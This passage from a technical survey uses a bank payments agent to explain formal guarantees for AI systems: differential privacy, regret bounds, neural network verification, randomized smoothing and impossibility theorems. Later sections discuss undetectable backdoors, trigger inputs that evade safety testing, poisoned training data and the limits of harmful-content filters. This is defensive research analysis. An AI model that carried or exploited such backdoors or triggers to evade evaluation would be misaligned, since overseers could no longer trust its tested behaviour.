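In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that models are more likely to memorize because they occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model with two billion weights. They had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so some of these completions may be good guesses. But in one case VaultGemma supplied the second half of a cryptographic hash, which nobody could guess from the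 first half. The hash probably occurred many times in the training data. These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives strong protection only to text that occurs in one training sequence or very few.

In practice, private training can protect repeated text much better than the group bound guarantees. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating some of them 50 times. Without clipping or noise, Gemma 2 reproduced 88% of the details that occurred ten times. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the four models reproduced any, even at 50 repeats, where the group bound has an ε of 250 and guarantees practically nothing. The noise was essential, since clipping alone raised one model's rate at 50 repeats from 62% to 83%. These results are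 encouraging, but they are evidence only about the prompts tested.

### The cost in accuracy

VaultGemma answers 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, VaultGemma scores 39% and Gemma 3 scores 61%. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, say the model performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier.

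*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that private models tend to state false facts rather than leave out rare facts they haven't learned. In the study, several models wrote encyclopedia articles from a title, and another language model checked each claim against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, the Wikipedia articles supported 40% of VaultGemma's claims and 50% of Gemma 3's. The figure was 39% for GPT-2, which came out before any of those articles existed.

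Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Their fine-tuning of a single model, GPT-J, on new articles about AI gives a cleaner comparison. The model scored 38% when fine-tuned without privacy, 34% at ε = 16 and 32% at ε = 8. It had scored 33% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it seems to have learned almost nothing from the articles. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise in training spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

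They also measured how often a small model must see an invented fact to learn it. Without noise, the model learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, the fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned no fact at any frequency they tried. These thresholds come from a small dataset and do not carry over to VaultGemma, which learned some facts at ε = 2 from trillions of tokens. The results do show that the conflict is hard to avoid, because a customer's secret and a supplier's rarely used account number are both strings that occur only a few times in the training data. The bank can avoid this by having its software look up account numbers, so that the agent never has to remember them.

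### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds for any ε, and somebody has to choose one. Hsu and colleagues propose an economic method. A person may suffer some harm, such as a higher insurance premium, even if a study never uses their record. Let E be the expected cost of that harm. Taking part multiplies it by at most e^ε, so it adds at most (e^ε − 1)E. If the analyst compensates N people for this out of a budget B, then

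(e^ε − 1) × E × N ≤ B

A smaller ε means more noise, which the analyst can offset by including more people. The study is feasible if some pair of ε and N meets both the budget and the accuracy target.

In one example, an analyst with $30,000 wants to estimate a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence. For film ratings, E is assumed to be $0.25, and a study of 20,000 people at ε = 0.0083 meets the accuracy target for about $40 in total compensation. Smokers fear a premium increase of $1,274 and see a 20% chance that their insurer will find out anyway, so E is $255, and no choice of ε and N meets the target within the budget.

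If the bank puts E at $10 per customer, ε = 2 could cost each customer up to $64, and ε = 0.1 up to about $1. Dollar figures make the choice of ε easier to discuss, but E depends on what other people would do with the information, which can't be derived from a theorem about the algorithm. In *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, Judson and Feigenbaum (2022) argue that no value of ε is right or wrong on purely technical grounds. For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau chose ε = 19.61, which makes e^ε about 330 million.

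Even a small ε limits only the added risk from using a person's record. Nanayakkara and Hullman stress that differential privacy does not prevent statistical inference. If the bank's model learns that most customers in a district pay late, an attacker can infer that a resident probably does too, even if the bank never used that resident's record.

The bank must also decide what counts as one record. If it protects each payment at ε = 2, a customer with 40 payments has an effective ε of 80. It can instead treat a customer's whole file as one record and clip the combined gradient, which requires more noise or more customers. Sinha and McKenna say that protection per user would be better where data map clearly to users, which web text does not. Even the bank's data map incompletely, because a supplier's details appear in the files of all the customers who pay it. The proof assumes that every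 record mentioning a given person has been identified, which is a measurement problem.

Finally, the code has to match the proof. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. They ran each program on two datasets that differed in one record, kept the random outputs of the privacy steps the same, and looked for differences beyond the declared limits. One library cleaned a copy of the data but then computed its result from the original. In another, certain settings reduced the noise to zero.

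They found no violation in JAX Privacy, which supplied VaultGemma's clipping and noise code. But such an audit can miss errors, and the VaultGemma team wrote its own code for sampling batches. The guarantee also doesn't cover the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which Google had built earlier without differential privacy. NIST, the US standards institute, has published guidelines to help buyers judge vendors' claims about differential privacy. An auditor can check most of these points with the code and training records, but not with the weights alone.

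### Regret bounds

Regret is a learner's total loss over time minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose the bank has 100 strategies for working out which account an invoice refers to, and doesn't know which will do best next year. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published an algorithm for this problem, Hedge, in 1997:

1. Give every strategy a weight of 1.
2. For each payment, pick a strategy at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
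3. After learning the correct account, multiply the weight of every strategy that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number.

The proof tracks the total weight. After T payments, the total is at least the weight of the best strategy, which is e^(−ηL*) if that strategy made L* errors. The total starts at N, the number of strategies. If Hedge has a chance p of erring on a payment, that payment multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηp + η²/8), by the same inequality that gives Hoeffding's bound. Write L for Hedge's expected number of errors, the sum of all the p. Then e^(−ηL*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + Tη²/8), and taking logarithms gives

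L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). For 100 strategies and one million payments, the bound is about 1,500 excess errors, or 0.15% of payments. For 10,000 strategies, it is about 2,100.

The proof assumes no probability distribution over payments. It holds even if a fraudster who knows the algorithm and all the weights writes every invoice, provided they cannot predict the random choice in step 2. The bank can ensure this by using a good random number generator.

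The bank also needs to know the correct account for every payment so that it can score all 100 strategies. If it learns only whether the payment it made was right, the standard bound is about 30,000 excess errors, or 3%. It may not learn even that if nobody reports a fraud.

Hedge can also have low regret and still make many errors. If a new kind of fraud fools all 100 strategies on a fifth of payments, Hedge can be wrong on slightly more than a fifth and still satisfy the bound. Regret also compares Hedge with each strategy only on the invoices the bank actually received. If the bank had used one strategy all year, fraudsters might have adapted to it, so the best strategy in hindsight might not have been the best one to use.

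### Online conformal prediction

Conformal prediction with 999 past payments requires the next payment to come from the same source. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès removed this condition in 2021 by adjusting the method after every prediction. In a simple version, scores run from 0 to 1, and the agent still lists every account with a score at or below a threshold q. To make the list miss the correct account 1% of the time, the bank raises q by 0.99γ after each miss and lowers it by 0.01γ after each success, where γ is a fixed step size.

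Over T payments with m misses, these changes add up to γ(m − 0.01T). But q can't drift far. Once it is at 1 or above, every list contains the correct account and q falls. Once it is below 0, every list misses and q rises. If q starts between 0 and 1, its total change is therefore at most 1 + γ, and dividing by γT gives

|m/T − 0.01| ≤ (1 + γ)/(γT)

With γ = 0.01 and a million payments, the share of misses must lie between 0.99% and 1.01%, whatever fraudsters do and however the payments change.

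The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it doesn't limit the length of the lists. An agent that listed every account for 99% of payments and none for the rest would also meet the target. Attackers can also exploit the way q adjusts. Each success lowers q by 0.0001, so 10,000 very easy payments can take it from 1 to 0. A fraudster who then sends difficult invoices could cause about 100 misses in a row before q is back at 1. The miss rate over all 10,100 payments would still be about 1%, as the theorem requires.

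### One irreversible error

A payment that ruins the bank adds only one to a count of errors. Measuring losses in money doesn't solve the problem, because Hedge needs losses between 0 and 1, so 1 has to stand for the largest possible loss. If that loss is $5 million, the bound on the excess loss is about 1,500 times as large, or $7.6 billion.

Regret can stay low even after a disaster. Suppose one wrong payment in March bankrupts the bank. Every strategy then fails on every later payment, because there is no money left to send. Hedge loses no more than the others in those rounds, so the rounds add nothing to its regret. The best strategy in hindsight would have avoided the bankruptcy, but the regret calculation leaves out the payments the bank could then have made.

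A regret bound is therefore useful in a low-stakes setting, where a few errors cannot do unacceptable harm before someone corrects them. AISI's safety case sketch uses regret only in this setting. For the bank, that means small payments it can reverse.

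## Proofs over a stated set of inputs

A proof over a stated set of inputs can show that a system will not make a ruinous payment on any invoice in that set. If the network is small enough, a program can use its weights to find either such a proof or an input that violates the property.

### A network checked by hand

Many networks consist of layers of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Suppose a tiny network helps the bank choose between two accounts. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ describe small edits to two fields of an invoice, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU units and adds their outputs:

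h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The money goes to the right account as long as y stays below 2.5. Testing can't settle whether it always does, because there are infinitely many possible edits. A verification tool works with bounds instead:

1. **Intervals.** Each sum lies between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This is too loose, because it lets x₂ be 1 in one unit and −1 in the other.
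2. **Linear bounds.** If a unit's sum z lies between −2 and 2, its output is at most z/2 + 1. Adding this bound for the two units gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, since x₂ cancels. So y is at most 3, which is better but still not enough.
3. **Splitting cases.** Each unit is either on or off. If both are on, y = 2x₁. If only one is on, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and if both are off, y is 0. In every case y is at most 2, which proves the property.

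If the limit were 1.5, the property would be false, because the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives y = 2. The tool would find this input in the case with both units on and return it as a counterexample, which anyone could confirm by running the network.

Each of a network's n units can be on or off, so there are up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Tools avoid most of them because the bounds often show that a unit is always on or always off. They also stop splitting once the linear bounds are enough to prove the property. Every known method still takes exponential time in the worst case.

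Anyone who has the weights can repeat the proof.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare these tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 3,373 questions in the main track. Each question asks whether a property holds for every input in a set, and the tools have a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting on graphics processors. It answered 3,164 questions, or 94%. These are its results on six of the 24 problem sets:

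| Networks | Weights | Questions | Property holds | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Power grid control | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Photograph classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

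The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how difficult a proof will be. Some of the questions about VGG-16 allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the design behind language models, are much harder, even with two or three layers and changes of one brightness level out of 255. However, the transformer questions exclude those that a simple method could settle.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One problem set uses image classifiers trained for this purpose. For changes of up to 2 brightness levels, the classifier with the most certified pictures labels 84% of test pictures correctly and provably keeps the correct label under any such change for 66%. For changes of up to 8 levels, the best figures are about 58% and 35%.

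The same tool also won in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it answered 2,575 questions in the main track, which works out at 95.4%. The share fell in 2026 because the main track grew from 16 problem sets to 24. It rose to 96.5% on the 16 sets that appeared in both years, but was 83% on the eight added sets. The biggest gain was on CIFAR-100, from 64.5% to 80%. Results on vision transformers did not improve, at 62.5% in 2025 and 61.5% in 2026. Some of the questions change each year, so small differences mean little.

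The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together, and find 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for the winner. Agate's developer partly blames a last-minute bug. The winner's mistake was on a problem set whose counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. Five tools had no recorded mistakes, including Vibecheck, which came second overall. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

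These counts of wrong proofs are probably too low, because the organizers usually learn that a proof is wrong only when another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT returned "holds" for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while the winning tool settled only 123. Few of those questions have known counterexamples, so the results can't be used to determine whether ACT is better or wrong. In 2025 the tool NNV reported proofs of 190 of the 200 properties on CIFAR-100. The organizers found 19 of those results to be wrong when they allowed a tolerance of one in a million in checking counterexamples.

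That tolerance matters because computers round numbers, while many of the tools assume exact arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. So a proof that holds in exact arithmetic may fail, very close to a decision boundary, for the network the bank runs. The organizers eventually want tools to output proofs that others can check, which would remove the need to trust the tool itself.

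### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analyzing the weights, so it works on much larger models. It turns a model into a new classifier that makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard result in 2019. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the model gives its most common answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every change to the input whose length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is less than

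R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and changing the input shifts the cloud. For a given p, the worst-case model has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, because the shift then carries as many copies as possible across it. That boundary lies at distance σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the input, and the answer keeps its majority until the input reaches it. Any other model with the same p keeps its majority answer for at least that distance.

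With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change any single value in a picture to any other in that range without changing the answer. If the attacker instead changes all 150,528 colour values of a VGG-16 picture equally, the same radius allows each to change by 0.003, which is less than one brightness level.

The developer has to estimate p by running the model. If the model gives the same answer on all of 300 noisy copies, p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the bank's failure-free test. If it gives the same answer on all of 10,000 copies, p is at least 0.9997, but the radius grows only to 1.72.

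The developer draws the noise, so the samples are independent by construction, but a certificate can still be false. At 95% confidence, a bank that tries to certify 1,000 invoices should expect up to 50 false certificates, while an exact proof from a correct tool is never false. Using more noisy copies can make false certificates very rare. About 700 copies that all get the same output support p = 0.99 at 99.9% confidence.

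The guarantee also covers the smoothed classifier, not the original model, so the bank would have to run the model hundreds of times on every invoice. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, point out that smoothing can't help a model that does badly on noisy inputs, because the smoothed classifier relies on the model's answers to those inputs.

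### Poisoned training data

Voting can also protect against an attacker who tampers with the training data. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed splitting the data into separate parts, training one model on each part and letting the models vote. The proof assumes that one bad record gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it. The attacker can then move one vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, adding or removing any k records can't change the result.

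If at most k of the training records are poisoned, the vote has the same result as it would have had without them, so the proof doesn't have to assume that the data are clean. The developer satisfies the premises by keeping the parts of the training data separate, and an auditor can check this in the training code.

Text is harder to certify because a model writes it one token at a time, and changing one token affects all the later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token before any of them continues. The certificate for a passage is the smallest of the certificates for its tokens. They also certify that poisoning can't produce a particular harmful output, a weaker property that is often more useful.

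Suppose 500 models vote on where to send a payment, with 240 votes for account A, 220 for B and 40 for a fraudster's account C. Ten poisoned records could be enough to tie A and B. To make C win, the attacker has to get it past both. If the attacker switches x votes to C, C has 40 + x and A and B share the other 460 − x, so C can't match both until x reaches 127.

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a model with one billion weights. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 records, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The models picked the right tool only 67% of the time, so a certified answer can still be wrong. Running all 500 on one processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

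Guarantees are much weaker for longer text. With 20 models trained on human preferences between replies, Ghitu and Wicker's best voting method guaranteed that about the first eight tokens, on average, would stay the same if one record was poisoned. With nine poisoned records, the average was about one token. Voting worked better in practice than the certificates guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covers, the attack that had worked best on a single model succeeded 6% of the time against the vote, down from 49% against the single model.

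These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so an attacker who had poisoned it could have influenced every vote.

### Certificates for prompts

No problem set in the competition's main track contains a language model that generates text. The best-scoring tool could not answer more than a third of the questions about the track's vision transformers, and a model with eight billion weights is about 100,000 times as large as those. Certificates for prompts therefore mostly use smoothing that hides words instead of adding Gaussian noise.

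Suppose a classifier decides whether a 20-word message asks for a payment, and each time it sees only four words chosen at random. If an attacker changes two words, the classifier sees exactly the same thing unless one of them is among the four. The chance of that is

1 − C(18, 4) / C(20, 4) = 37%

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. So the probability of any answer can change by at most 0.37. If the right answer started at 0.95, it keeps a majority, and no change to two words can alter the result. For three words the chance is 51%, and the certificate fails.

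A model given four words in 20 will often misinterpret the message. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fills the gaps with synonyms and multiplies the limit of 0.37 by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how stable the meaning is after the replacement. A smaller factor certifies more changed words, but someone then has to show that the factor is right. *CluCERT* also uses a language model to shorten the input to its most informative words. The certificate counts changes to this shortened text, so an edit that alters which words are kept can count as several changes.

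Zhou and colleagues offer certificates for models with seven to eight billion weights, on tasks where the first token gives the answer. The certificates cover random changes to a prompt, such as typing errors or different formatting. For m prompts, the probability is at least 1 − φ that a given output score moves on none of them by more than

C + √(V × m / φ)

where C limits the average shift and V the variance. For 100 prompts and φ = 5%, the square root comes to 45 standard deviations, so this version of the bound is useful only if the score hardly varies. Zhou and colleagues reduce C by subtracting a correction from the score. The bank could use such a certificate for honest typing errors, but a fraudster's changes are not random.

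### Choosing the set

A tool can only prove properties over a set of inputs that someone has specified, and the sets that are easy to specify are often not the ones that matter. One benchmark in the competition covers indoor object recognition by robots, with camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but a moving robot leaves the certified range almost immediately.

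Sets of word changes can also include changes that should alter the answer. The account number on an invoice is a single word, and if a supplier corrects it, the payment should go to the new account. A proof that no one-word change redirects the payment would therefore prove that the system behaves badly. The bank would have to exclude such words from the set, probably including "not".

For the competition's sentence classifiers, researchers tried to capture meaning. These classifiers are meant to recognize requests such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. The researchers generated many rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn each rewording into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. A tool then checked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in each box, and found that it does for 418 boxes and fails for 662.

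Neither result shows how the classifier handles real sentences. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box that the proof covers. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

The set of "every harmful request" is even harder to define. Ghitu and Wicker can rule out a given dangerous phrase, but the same advice can be worded in many other ways. A set that contained them all would need a definition of harm precise enough for a program to use, and nobody has one. The bank can use the set "every invoice within two words of this one", but a fraudster can write an invoice outside that set.

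### Networks with a few inputs

This objection is much weaker when a network has few inputs and a narrow job. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, including the other aircraft's distance and speed. Each input is a physical quantity with known limits, so the possible inputs form a five-dimensional box, and engineers can state properties in physical terms. For example, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

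When researchers first tried to verify these networks in 2017, some questions took days to answer and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The 47 counterexamples are useful too, because engineers can retrain the network or use a simpler method in the regions where it fails.

The 139 proofs don't prove that aircraft won't collide, because the ten properties cover only part of the input range. Another problem set, for control tasks with two to six inputs, covers all of a bounded range. The winner proved six of the set's 12 properties and found counterexamples to the other six. Those proofs also rely on a model of how the controlled system moves.

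The bank could use the same approach for a small network that scores payments from five numbers, such as the amount and the age of the account. A tool might prove that raising the amount never lowers the risk score anywhere in the input range. The competition includes properties of this kind for networks that manage databases and video streaming, and the winner produced proofs for all 194 questions in that set. But if the payments agent misreads the amount on an invoice, the network will base its score on the wrong amount, even though the proof still holds.

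## Impossibility theorems and what they rule out

A verification tool can prove that one network is safe on a stated set of inputs but reach no answer for another network. Several theorems show that no tool, test or filter, however good, can handle every such case. Each theorem rules out a method that works for all cases in a particular class, so its relevance to the bank depends on which cases it covers and what it assumes.

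### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The theorem covers any property, such as never paying account C, that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack.

To see why, suppose a checker could decide for every program whether it ever pays account C. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q with its payments switched off, then pays C if Q finishes. The new program pays C exactly when Q finishes, so the checker could also decide whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

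Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is right about every program. It still allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", as well as proofs about particular programs, including learned models. For instance, if software can only pay accounts on a fixed list, we can prove that it never pays any other account.

The theorem also depends on programs that can run forever, while a network with fixed weights does a limited amount of calculation for each token. In principle, a computer could check every prompt of 1,000 tokens, because there are finitely many. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 such prompts, so the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

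Glukhov and colleagues used Rice's theorem to show that censoring a language model's outputs is undecidable, a result that *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes as difficult to apply to real models. The result comes closer to applying when an agent writes and runs its own programs. Even then, a bank dealing with such an agent doesn't have to predict what those programs will do, because its payment software can check each payment as it comes.

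### Errors that calibration forces

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often a language model states false facts. The bound holds even under ideal conditions, where the training data are independent draws from one source. Its main premise is that the model is calibrated, which here means that if we group statements by how likely the model is to produce them, each group has the same total probability under the model as in the source.

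As *Innovation* (2026) restates the bound, a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate roughly equal to the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact from the source did not occur in the training data. The bound also assumes that few of the plausible unseen statements are true, and that the training data give little indication of which ones are.

Suppose the missing mass is 20%, meaning that facts absent from the training data have a total probability of 20% in the source. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would give them a total probability of 100% instead of 80%, so it would not be calibrated. A calibrated model has to give about 20% to statements it has not seen, and nearly all of those are false.

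The bank can use Alan Turing and I. J. Good's method to estimate the missing mass as the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 6,000 of 30,000 training examples contain a supplier's account number that appears in no other example, the estimate is 20%.

More data can reduce the problem, but it can also weaken the theorem, because the error term in the basic version grows with the number of examples. If one plausible unseen statement in a million is true, the bound gives no information once there are about a million examples. *Innovation* explains that Kalai and Vempala remove this dependence with another assumption, roughly that no unseen statement is likely to be much more common than the rest.

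*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the analysis to errors in general. It shows that the objectives used in training lead to errors even if the training data contain none, and its proof does not rely on next-word prediction or the transformer architecture.

The calibration theorem applies to every trained model that meets its premises, but a developer can build a system that breaks the main one, calibration. For example, a program that answers from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents an account number, but it is uncalibrated in the theorem's sense.

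### Triggers that tests miss

A model may also behave well on almost every test input and badly on a few. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that misbehave only on trigger inputs. If a share ε of test inputs contain a trigger, the chance that m random tests include none is (1 − ε)^m, as in the bank's failure-free test. A 95% chance of including at least one therefore takes about ln(20)/ε tests. For a trigger that appears once in a million test inputs, that is about 3.0 million tests. The bank's 30,000 tests would have only a 3% chance of including it.

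The error can be large if triggers are common in use. Let δ be their share there, and let L be the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and others. Srivastava considers a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically without a trigger. For any method of estimating the risk in use from m random tests, the expected error on at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

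If the tests contain no trigger, both models give the same results and so get the same risk estimate, which can't be close to both true risks when those risks are far apart. Suppose 10% of payments in use contain a trigger, and one model gets all of them wrong. After 30,000 tests with ε at one in a million, the expected error of the risk estimate is at least 2.4 percentage points for at least one of the models, while the bank's target error rate is 0.01%.

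Choosing each prompt in light of earlier answers may not help a tester find triggers. Srivastava proves that if the trigger set is random in a suitable way, any strategy with m queries has at most an mε chance of finding a trigger. But the same randomness makes triggers just as rare in use, on average. They can be much more common in use than in tests only if something favours them in use.

Srivastava's cryptographic theorem covers an attacker who can produce triggers at will. It assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Then there are models and conditions of use for which every input in use is a trigger, yet no efficient tester without the secret can tell the unsafe model from a safe one. This holds only if the tester can do no more than query the model and has no other way to compute the function, because a tester who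 could compute it could also make triggers.

Access to the model's internal workings can get around these limits. Suppose a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal state, flags 95% of trigger inputs and 5% of other inputs. If it flags 14% of payments after deployment, then triggers make up (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 10%, of those payments. The calculation relies on both rates, which must be measured, and measuring the 95% rate requires some trigger inputs.

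Similarly, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* shows that a certificate about the test period does not guarantee how a system will behave later.

### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave on inputs its creator can recognize or produce. If the bank buys its model, a dishonest supplier might have planted one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results about backdoors.

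One impossibility theorem shows that every model has a backdoored version that no efficient tester can distinguish from the original by querying alone. The proof assumes that there are digital signatures nobody can forge without a secret key.

Under a cryptographic assumption, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in models trained with certain methods that use random features, and no efficient auditor can detect it, even with access to the architecture, weights and training data. The trainer can do this while using the prescribed algorithm and data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training.

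Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. When auditors have the weights, the proof covers only particular training methods. It also doesn't rule out checking the training itself. If a bank buying a classifier supplies the random numbers and can repeat the training exactly, it can compare the result with the model it received. The bank can then check that the supplier trained the model honestly instead of having to assume it.

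Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker with less control, who can introduce a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on m such examples installs the attacker's rule, the training procedure is an efficient way to learn that rule from m examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the procedure and recover the rule with similar accuracy. Training therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

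Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together. Both stayed at chance when the key was random and made learning the rule as hard as solving a standard cryptographic problem.

So poisoned labels alone cannot give a trained model a cryptographically protected backdoor. The defender still needs the weights and labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko notes that these examples come from red-teaming or analysis after an incident, and that an attacker can make them hard to find. The theorem is about reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor.

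### Filters outside the model

Many developers put a filter in front of a model to reject harmful prompts, or behind it to reject harmful outputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on both kinds of filter.

One impossibility theorem limits what prompt filters can do. For every sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

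If the model shares a secret with the attacker, the result extends to every polynomial-time filter, including filters slower than the model. This version needs only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist. Ball and colleagues also prove a version in which the model has a public key that the filter can see.

For outputs, they prove that for every model there is a second model whose outputs are harmful under some definition of harm, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs. This result also holds when the filter runs for longer than the model. Another theorem extends the limits to filters that rewrite prompts, provided a watermark can survive the rewriting.

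Ball and colleagues accept that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses often foreshadow real ones. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016 through a flaw that had once seemed theoretical. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and use that conclusion to criticize a proposal by Bengio and colleagues to use an AI without goals as a guardrail for AI agents.

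That conclusion goes further than the theorems, which show only that filters fail for some models. The output theorem also relies on a definition of harm chosen to suit the model. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. A payment above the bank's limit is easy to recognize, so the theorem doesn't rule out the spending limit, though it might rule out a filter meant to catch every subtly fraudulent payment plan.

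The bank can also avoid the premise about varied prompts by showing the agent only an amount and a supplier from a fixed list. Innocent free-text invoices can take a huge number of forms, which leaves room to hide something in them. The restricted input leaves very little room.

### Predicting the number of mistakes

Spelda and Stritecky ask whether anyone can predict how many mistakes a model will make when it answers a restricted request. They treat the model as a learner that gets feedback after every step, and the safe responses as a class of rules it might follow. They assume realizability, which here means the class contains the right response and the model can give it.

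In this setting, the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes is the Littlestone dimension. Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2017 that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it to within a constant factor for every class of rules. Their proof assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve, even with algorithms that make random choices. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the number of unsafe mistakes can be unpredictable.

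Useful upper bounds are still possible. With 1,000 rules, one of them always right, a learner can follow the majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Each time the learner is wrong, at least half of those rules drop out, so it makes at most nine mistakes. The lowest possible bound may be much smaller and hard to find, but a bank that can tolerate nine mistakes doesn't need to know it.

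Spelda and Stritecky also argue that the result helps safety, because attackers can't approximate the number of mistakes the model could make in the worst case either. This seems a weak defence, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can find it without that estimate.

### "Some model" and trained models

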